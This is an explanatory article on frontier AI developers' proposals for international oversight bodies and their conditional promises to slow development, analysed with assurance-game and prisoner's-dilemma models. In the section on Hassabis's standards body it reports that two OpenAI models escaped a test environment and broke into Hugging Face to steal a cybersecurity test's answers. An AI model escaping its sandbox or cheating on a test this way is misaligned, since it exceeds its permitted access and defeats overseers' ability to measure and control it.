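# AI companies' calls for international oversight and their conditional promises to slow down

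## Why does an AI company say it cannot slow down alone?

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google, through its subsidiary Google DeepMind. They compete with Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms. Since 2023, the heads of several frontier developers have asked governments for an international body to oversee advanced AI. They have also said, more urgently in 2026, that they would slow down if their competitors did, but that none of them can do so alone.

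Restraint is any deliberate choice by a developer to build or release less, or more slowly, than it could. Pacing is a mild form of restraint in which the developer keeps improving AI capabilities, but at a slower rate. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for pacing, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin attributed the industry's preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism. If somebody is going to invent the technology eventually, an indefinite pause looks pointless, but slowing development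 might leave time to build safeguards.

### Why second place looks worse than it used to

Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which may speed up progress with each round. In the full version, a system designs and builds its own successor. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026 and written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, said that the company had not reached that point but that parts of the process were already happening. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging. In a standing test where Claude rewrites a small model's training code to make it run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. People still chose which problems to work on. In September Amodei wrote that AI had advanced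 "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation.

In an ordinary market, a company that is three months behind can expect to be about three months behind a year later. But if AI models do the research and better models do it faster, the leader improves faster than the follower and the gap widens. Some people expect the leader to eventually gain what philosophers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, in which case the follower may never catch up.

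*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a leader could keep such a lead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Rivals can steal the leader's model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centres that run it. The paper adds that very fast self-improvement makes the developer more likely to lose control of its own system, in which case nobody holds the advantage. Self-improving AI therefore raises both the reward for winning a race and the danger of running one, and much of what follows depends on which grows faster.

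### From company to rival to government and back

If company A holds back its next model because its managers think the model is coming too soon, customers, investors and researchers can move to company B, which has not slowed down. B then releases the kind of model A feared, and A has less influence over how it is built. Favaro and Clark conceded that one laboratory could pause immediately, but thought this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". The companies also have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings at valuations above a trillion dollars when their chief executives called for a slowdown, and Martin noted that AI shares fell that week.

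A could ask B to slow down with it. But an agreement between rivals to hold back their products could violate competition law. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. So A turns to its government, which could bind both companies with a single rule.

The government faces A's problem on a larger scale because a rule that binds A and B does not bind companies abroad. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House treats AI as a contest with China and that Congress is too divided to act.

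The same reasoning applies in Beijing. A Chinese limit on Alibaba or DeepSeek would help American companies for as long as they kept building, and an appeal from one of them does little to settle whether they would stop. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's June appeal came days after the company had reportedly filed for its stock market listing. The Chinese companies carry on, and opponents of limits in Washington then cite their progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba's newly announced plans and its budget of more than 53 billion dollars. Washington declines to act, and the American company still faces the competition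 that kept it from slowing down alone.

In the domestic-foreign trap, an AI company will not slow down while its rivals at home keep going, and its government will not slow them all down while rivals abroad keep going. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, describes the same pressure on "each company—and country".

The trap can arise even if nobody is racing, as long as each side believes the other is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited 2025 research that found no good public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and they warned that if a country races because it wrongly believes a rival is racing, the rival may start to race too.

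### Bargaining at two tables

The trap is partly foreign and partly domestic. Political science has a standard model for such problems, which Putnam (1988) called a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. A national leader plays at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with the leader's own legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other.

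A government that negotiates an international agreement also has to get it accepted at home. Sometimes this requires a formal vote, such as the two-thirds Senate vote that an American treaty needs, but Putnam included any process in which people at home can decide whether the agreement succeeds. A government's win-set is the range of international agreements it could get accepted at home. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so wide win-sets make an agreement more likely. But a narrow win-set can help a negotiator get better terms, because the negotiator can truthfully say that a proposal would never be accepted at home.

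Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to free its oil prices. In each country, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. Foreign pressure gave the minority the extra support it needed, but Putnam argued that the pressure would have failed without that minority.

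He also distinguished two ways an agreement can collapse. In a voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it benefits from cheating, while in an involuntary one, the leader means to keep the promise but cannot get it approved at home. Both are risks for an AI agreement. Frontier developers take part in the domestic negotiations, where they can widen or narrow the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home.

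### One company, one rival

A small example shows how much depends on what each company expects the other to do. Two equally matched companies each choose once between pacing and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. Each number is the overall value of an outcome to the company itself, including profit, market position and the risk of disaster.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
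| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

The company should pace if the rival is sure to pace, because it then gets 4 instead of 3, and race if the rival is sure to race, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pace if it is confident enough that the other will too.

Pacing is the better choice only if the company is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will pace too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing earns 4*p* on average, because the company gets 4 if the rival paces and nothing otherwise. Racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. At a probability of 60%, pacing earns 2.4 and racing earns 2.6, so two companies that would both rather pace end up racing, even though each thinks the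 other will probably pace.

Involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep an agreement but cannot get it accepted at home, can produce the same result between governments. Suppose a foreign government is 90% likely to want to keep an agreement and, if it does, has a 70% chance of getting it accepted at home. The chance that it slows down is 63%, just short of the threshold, even though bad faith is unlikely.

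More rivals make pacing harder to justify. Suppose the company has five rivals that decide independently, and a single one racing is enough to spoil the benefit of pacing. The chance that all five pace must then exceed 2/3, so each must be about 92% likely to pace (0.922⁵ ≈ 2/3). If each is 90% likely, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Researchers at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion using a different model, in which each additional firm leads the others to shift resources from safety to speed.

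### When racing wins whatever the rival does

The result changes if a company that races while its rival paces gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because self-improving AI turns a short lead into a lasting one. Racing is now better against a pacing rival, by 5 to 4, and still better against a racing rival, by 2 to 0. The company no longer needs to predict what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, when both could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

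A penalty can make pacing the better choice here, even though confidence in the rival cannot. Suppose an authority punishes any company that races, whatever the others do, with an expected penalty of *f*. Racing then yields 5 − *f* against a pacing rival and 2 − *f* against a racing one. If *f* is between 1 and 2, pacing is the better reply to a rival that paces, and racing is the better reply to one that races. This restores the assurance game, and pacing is the better choice when *p* is above 2 − *f*. If *f* is above 2, pacing is better whatever the rival does.

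| Payoff for racing alone | Expected penalty | Needed chance that a single rival paces | Needed chance for each of five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | above 67% | above 92% |
| 5 | none | no chance is high enough | no chance is high enough |
| 5 | 1.5 | above 50% | above 87% |
| 5 | 2.5 | any | any |

Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch one secret racer in four, the punishment has to exceed 4 to restore the assurance game, and exceed 8 to make slowing down the better choice whatever the other side does. This is why so much of the debate over a slowdown concerns detection. Within one country, a government can fine every company. No comparable authority has power over Washington and Beijing, so they would have to penalize each other, for instance through sanctions or by cutting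 off access to chips.

### Which game is it?

Axios' headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, gave one answer, and Martin also used "prisoner's dilemma" for how the companies see their position. Anthropic's account is less consistent. Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected the company to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. A company that means this prefers the payoff of 4 from slowing down together to whatever it could get by racing alone, so it is describing an assurance game. In the next paragraph they called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on while the others stop could inherit the lead. That sounds much more like the prisoner's dilemma. The two passages are consistent only if verification, with some penalty for being caught, turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game,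 and Anthropic did make verification a condition.

Scholars disagree along the same line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. They then lowered the value of racing alone to 3, because a winner might not dominate, and that of a mutual race to 1, because of the risks. They concluded that racing no longer dominates, but their figures barely support this. A company still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back (3 either way) and gains by racing if its rival races (1 against 0), so racing remains the safer choice. The value of racing alone would have to fall below 3 for this to become an assurance game. They are still right that the payoffs are open to argument and that policy can change them.

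Roussel and colleagues tried to identify what the payoffs depend on, using a model in which two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with racing assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. When both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. When they fear it much less than they fear losing, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma falls in this region. The region in between is an assurance game, where each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. Since states act on the risk they perceive, a frightening incident could move them from one region to another without any change in the technology.

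### The worth of a conditional pledge

A conditional pledge is a promise to slow or stop only if others do the same. In the assurance game, a company will want to keep this promise, because once its rival slows down, slowing down is also its own most profitable choice. The difficulty is getting the rival to believe the promise. Open records and outside inspectors help by making the rival confident enough to slow down too.

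In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise requires the company to slow down once its rival does, even though it would then get 5 from racing and only 4 from slowing. Only the penalty for breaking the promise gives the company a reason to keep it.

An outsider cannot tell from the wording which of these promises a company has made. In both games, a company gains from a rival's restraint even if it intends to race itself (its payoff rises from 2 to 3 in one and from 2 to 5 in the other), so it has a reason to encourage that restraint either way. As long as nobody else slows down, the company gives up nothing by making the pledge.

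### What the example leaves out

Real companies choose repeatedly and watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the assurance game, and at high risk only pacing is. Profit-seeking firms could therefore slow down without a treaty if they judged the danger great enough. But they may still race even when safety research nearly keeps up with capabilities.

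Companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh found that the longer this lag, the harder pacing is to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before others notice and respond.

Repeating a game can ease a dilemma, but it can also create one. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn more in any single round than two careful ones, but they can do worse over the whole race. Two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who always cut corners can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the chance of disaster is above about 13%, both would do better to be careful, yet cutting corners remains tempting in every round.

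The example also treats the companies as equals. A company that is behind may have little to lose, and under some conditions in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The five rivals are probably not independent either. If they all respond to the same treaty or the same inspectors, they will tend to hold back together or race together, so requiring each to be 92% likely to pace is too strict. But a shared loss of trust could also start them all racing at once.

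Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits, so the payoffs leave out everyone outside the companies. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore the losses to society. A race that is profitable for both companies can therefore still be bad for the people exposed to the risk.

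## What kind of international body have company leaders proposed?

A promise to slow down if rivals do is of little use unless someone can check whether they have and penalize those that haven't. Company leaders have proposed several bodies to do this since 2023. Most would be international from the start, but one would begin as an American body. The proposals also differ in which countries would join and whether Chinese developers would have to comply.

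### An agency for every large project

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

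They wanted "something like an IAEA" for such systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. The new agency would oversee any AI project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. It could inspect the project's systems, require audits and test whether the systems met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set the level of security around it. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

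The authors also suggested two ways to control the speed of development. Major governments could set up a single project for the leading developers to join, or the developers could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The authors gave no figure for this limit. Unlike the threshold, which would determine which projects the agency watched, the yearly limit would control how fast those projects could go. It would also apply continuously from the day everyone accepted it, whereas the bodies that company leaders proposed in June and July 2026 would use a slowdown only if it became necessary.

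To apply a yearly limit, the agency would have to measure capability, which is hard because a model can improve greatly in mathematics and barely at all in biology. Outsiders can track compute and energy use more easily, and "Governance of superintelligence" expresses hope that this tracking would make the agency workable. But it also says that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and that the number of developers is growing fast, and it gives these as reasons why stopping the technology would require "something like a global surveillance regime". The same trends would make the agency's work harder. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, a threshold set at the old level would miss that developer, and a lower threshold would bring in many more projects to inspect.

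The authors expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily first and individual countries to impose it later. They did not explain what would happen to a country that refused to admit inspectors.

### Altman's speeches in Abu Dhabi and New Delhi

Two weeks later, on a tour of world capitals, Altman repeated the idea in Abu Dhabi. According to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), he cited the IAEA as a case where the world had agreed to put guard rails around a very dangerous technology. AI, he said, was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". He urged his audience to "come together as a globe" but did not discuss the body's membership or powers.

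Altman returned to the subject at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he now thought early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He said the world "may need something like the IAEA", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*, and that this body should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. He also warned that centralizing the technology "in one company or country could lead to ruin".

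Altman's estimate of the time left was much shorter than in 2023, but his proposal was no more detailed. In 2023 he and his co-authors had at least listed what the agency could do.

### A slowdown "when needed"

In May 2026 OpenAI said it would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, told reporters this hours before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that Lehane suggested building the body by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries were creating. But White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

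On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out a broader plan for the company in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One goal would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society could keep up. They too blamed commercial and national competition, whose incentives they called "hard to escape".

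They wrote about slowing down, not pausing. They did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, on what evidence, or whether a company could refuse. The first goal they listed for OpenAI was an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that people need such systems to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. The international organization would therefore later have to slow down a process that OpenAI is now trying to speed up.

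### Access for those who follow the rules

Altman described a more specific body in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarized the article. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would meet in "a US-led international forum", which would set standards and provide impartial analysis of the capabilities and risks of AI systems. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Altman saw the forum as a check on the laboratories and on the commercial pressure to race unsafely. He again cited the IAEA, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

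The agency proposed in 2023 would have overseen companies because their projects were large. The forum would instead offer countries and companies access to AI in return for accepting its standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said the forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

Altman wrote that companies develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It is not obvious how a forum under American leadership would let citizens of other countries do so. Their governments could take part, but a government that disliked the terms would have to accept them or lose access to the technology.

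Analysts writing for the think tank Brookings argued that any AI standard needs enforcement comparable to that behind international financial rules. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and the Basel Committee sets them for banks. Both sets of rules look voluntary, but in practice financial markets shut out countries on the task force's blacklist, and national regulators enforce the Basel capital rules. Compliance may also be harder to check for AI because, as SiliconANGLE pointed out, outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train frontier models, whereas inspectors can walk around an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

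### A standards body for the American market

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

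The new body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published it openly. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

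Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the review period would be at least 30 days. That rule would be stricter than "up to", which would allow a developer to hand over its model only a few days before launch.

Hassabis also wrote that the body could tighten the regime if the danger grew, including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He wrote nothing else about the slowdown. A body under federal oversight might help with the competition-law problem, because companies would be following its decision instead of making a deal among themselves. But he did not say whether a company could refuse to slow down.

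In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and hoped to have it running before the end of the year. Among his rivals, Altman called the plan "thoughtful", Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also praised it. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, and in September he proposed his own three-step plan.

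Critics doubted that a body could police the companies that pay for it. Kahn cited FINRA, which gained the power to put a warning label on high-risk brokerage firms. It labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory. Large companies can also afford a complicated certification process more easily than startups, so the rules might entrench the developers who asked for them.

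Another weakness is that the tests come just before release, but a company can use a powerful model internally long before that or never release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. Such reviews could also miss recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. Of the powers Hassabis proposed, the coordinated slowdown comes closest to addressing this problem, but he described it in the least detail.

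### The employees' request for tools

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier developers published the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that these tools do not yet exist and that society "may need the option to buy time".

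The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, though some news coverage suggested they had. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, said they were urging Washington "to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the request accurately and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". The request covers only automated AI development, and it does not specify a body, members or a threshold.

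*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,224 a day later and had reached 1,324 by early August, when the software developer Simon Willison noted it. A later copy of the page lists 1,386.

The signatories were a small part of the workforce but included many senior people. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on rough estimates, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Sutskever, who helped write the 2023 proposal and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Mowshowitz found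 xAI conspicuously missing.

Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. "We helped participate in the language on that," Altman told reporters, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SmarterX. He also said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported.

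A company gives up nothing by endorsing a request to develop tools, so the endorsements are weak evidence that either company would accept a slowdown. The employees' signatures are better evidence, at least of what people inside the companies fear. Some employees went well beyond the shared text. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that trying to build the trust and infrastructure to act at short notice was prudent.

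Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was a deliberate and sensible compromise because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, found the statement decent by 2024 standards but "still softpedaling". He objected that phrases such as "security measures" make the problem sound routine, when he doubts that any such measure could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

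### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who belongs | Is China in? | What triggers action | What the body may order | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency, May 2023 | Every project above a threshold | Not named, but its large projects would count | Crossing a capability or compute threshold | Inspections, audits, safety tests, limits on deployment | An international authority, after voluntary and national steps |
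| Altman's speeches, June 2023 and February 2026 | The whole world | Not named | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Lehane's body, May 2026 | Countries around the world, under US leadership | Yes, as a member | Not specified | Safety standards | Not specified |
| Altman and Pachocki's organization, June 2026 | The leading AI projects | Not named | Safety work falling behind | A coordinated slowdown | Not specified |
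| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Countries and companies that follow its rules, under US leadership | Could join on those terms | Breaking the rules | Standards, and loss of access | The forum, through access to models and markets |
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | Frontier developers, under US oversight | No seat, but covers Chinese models sold in the US | Scoring above benchmark thresholds | Tests before release, later a bar on US deployment, a coordinated slowdown | Nobody at first, then the US |
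| The employees' statement, July 2026 | No body yet, only an international effort with US support | Not named | None | Nothing | Nobody |

In three years, none of these proposals has specified a condition that would trigger a slowdown. OpenAI's 2023 threshold and Hassabis's benchmarks determine only which projects or models a body would examine. The phrases "when needed" and "if deemed necessary" leave the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. The yearly limit proposed in 2023 would have avoided this problem because it needs no trigger.

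A similar idea returned in November 2026, when Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would limit how far capability can advance before safeguards catch up, rather than how fast it grows, as the 2023 idea would have done.

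### From a universal agency to an American club

As written, the proposals moved from an agency overseeing everyone towards a membership group led by the United States. In May 2023, OpenAI wanted an international authority over any project above a certain threshold. By July 2026, Altman wanted the United States to lead a forum that rewarded members with access, and Hassabis wanted an American body that controlled access to the American market. Axios found that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all wanted Washington to set the terms for a body with international reach.

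The change was less steady than those dates suggest. Altman had already called for a US-led global coalition in July 2024, to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI (Fortune, 2024). He then returned to the IAEA model in New Delhi, and the June 2026 memo does not propose American leadership. In September, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the United States to lead work on technical standards. The next day, Altman asked the UN Security Council for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hassabis presented his proposed American body as a starting point for shared international standards, so his plan does not count as a retreat from a universal agency either.

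The kind of body that company leaders propose may depend partly on their audience. Altman proposed the universal agency to audiences in Abu Dhabi and New Delhi, while Lehane described American leadership to reporters in Washington. In Putnam's terms, American leadership makes a body easier to accept at the domestic table, where the White House was unwilling to hand authority over AI to the world, but harder to accept in Beijing.

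### Would rivals be bound too?

The companies argue for waiting to slow down until there is an international body, because they claim it would hold their rivals back too. A universal agency would do this directly if China joined and let inspectors in. A club would have to influence outsiders by withholding benefits they want, which would work better on some outsiders than on others.

Once its tests were mandatory, a body like the one Hassabis proposed would bind American developers, who could hardly give up their home market. That would deal with the domestic half of the trap. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests too. Kahn thought the standards might even spread abroad, much as many countries' drug regulators already rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration.

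Chinese developers are harder to influence. Access to American models is a weak reward for companies that can build nearly as good ones. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that Kahn described as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chips would give the United States more leverage, since China still lags in the most advanced ones, but the United States already restricts their sale and so has less left to withhold.

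In the earlier example, a company gets 5 if it races alone, 4 if both companies pace, 2 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. Suppose a mandatory American body imposes an expected penalty of 2.5 on an American company that races, but only 0.5 on a Chinese company with few American customers. The American company then does better by pacing, whatever its rival does. The Chinese company gets 4.5 by racing against a pacing rival and 4 by pacing with it, so it races. The American company ends up with 0, when it would have had 2 without any agreement. A company that foresees this has good reason to resist binding rules at home until China joins, so both companies keep racing.

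Other countries could change the result by adopting the same standard. If the Chinese company's penalty for losing each large market is 0.5, losing three brings the penalty to 1.5. Pacing then becomes its better choice if it is more than 50% confident that its American rival will pace too. The blacklist in finance works roughly this way. However, this approach fails against a developer that has no foreign customers. Kahn pointed out that a government building a powerful model for its own military would not care about access to the American market, and that such a model could still be a catastrophic risk to people everywhere.

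Even with a large enough penalty, that 50% would be hard to reach, because Beijing would have to believe that an American-led body would hold American companies back even though the American president has said he wants to stay ahead. Lehane's version, with China as a member, comes closest to addressing this, but he did not say whether Chinese inspectors would be allowed to inspect American laboratories.

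## What have companies promised to do if their rivals slow down too?

Suppose an AI company promised to stop training bigger models for six months if a named auditor confirmed that its three largest rivals had stopped, and to forfeit a billion dollars it had already deposited with a bank if it broke that promise. This imaginary pledge has five parts: a condition, a judge of whether the condition is met, an action, a duration and a penalty. Leaving out any of them makes the promise easier to evade. For example, the company could insist that a rival hasn't really stopped if there is no judge, resume training after a few days if there is no set duration, or abandon the pledge without losing money if there is no penalty.

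Frontier developers have made conditional pledges since at least 2018. None of the best-known ones has all five parts.

### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

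The pledge in OpenAI's Charter takes effect when a rival is winning, whereas most later pledges take effect when rivals slow down. OpenAI therefore promised to accept the outcome worth 0 in the earlier example, where one company holds back and the other races ahead. But OpenAI would decide how close the rival was to winning and whether it cared enough about safety, and companies seldom judge their competitors that favorably. The Charter sets no duration for the pledge and no penalty for breaking it. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, AI might not advance more slowly, because the rival would gain OpenAI's researchers and computers. But the rival would have less reason to hurry.

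In April 2025, OpenAI adopted the opposite kind of condition, which allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The condition is part of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards a model with those abilities must have. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

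There is a reasonable case for the clause, because OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing its users dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. But if several companies had such a clause, the least careful company could set the standard for all of them. If three companies' safeguards rated 10, 8 and 3 on some scale, for example, the two more careful companies could cut theirs to just above 3. The main protection against this is the rule that a cut must not meaningfully add to the overall risk, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a cut does.

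### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic used to promise to pause training regardless of what its rivals did. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures, and resume once those measures caught up. The action and its duration were clear, but Anthropic was the main judge of its own compliance and could rewrite the policy.

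In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued at full speed. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped.

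In its new policy, Anthropic makes a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Requiring that Anthropic be ahead makes some sense, because a company in the lead has room to wait, while one that is already behind may only fall further behind. But it also means the promise lapses as soon as a rival catches up.

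By September, the condition seemed close to being met. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", and Anthropic's chief executive was warning of catastrophic damage within a year. But Karpf was judging commercial success, and a company can lead in sales without having the most capable model. Only Anthropic's leaders decide whether the condition is met, so an outsider cannot show that they have broken the promise.

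### January 2026: a pause that nobody could enforce

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought he would. This condition would be very hard to meet, because Hassabis would need to know what everyone else was going to do, and a single well-funded start-up that refused to pause could release him from the promise.

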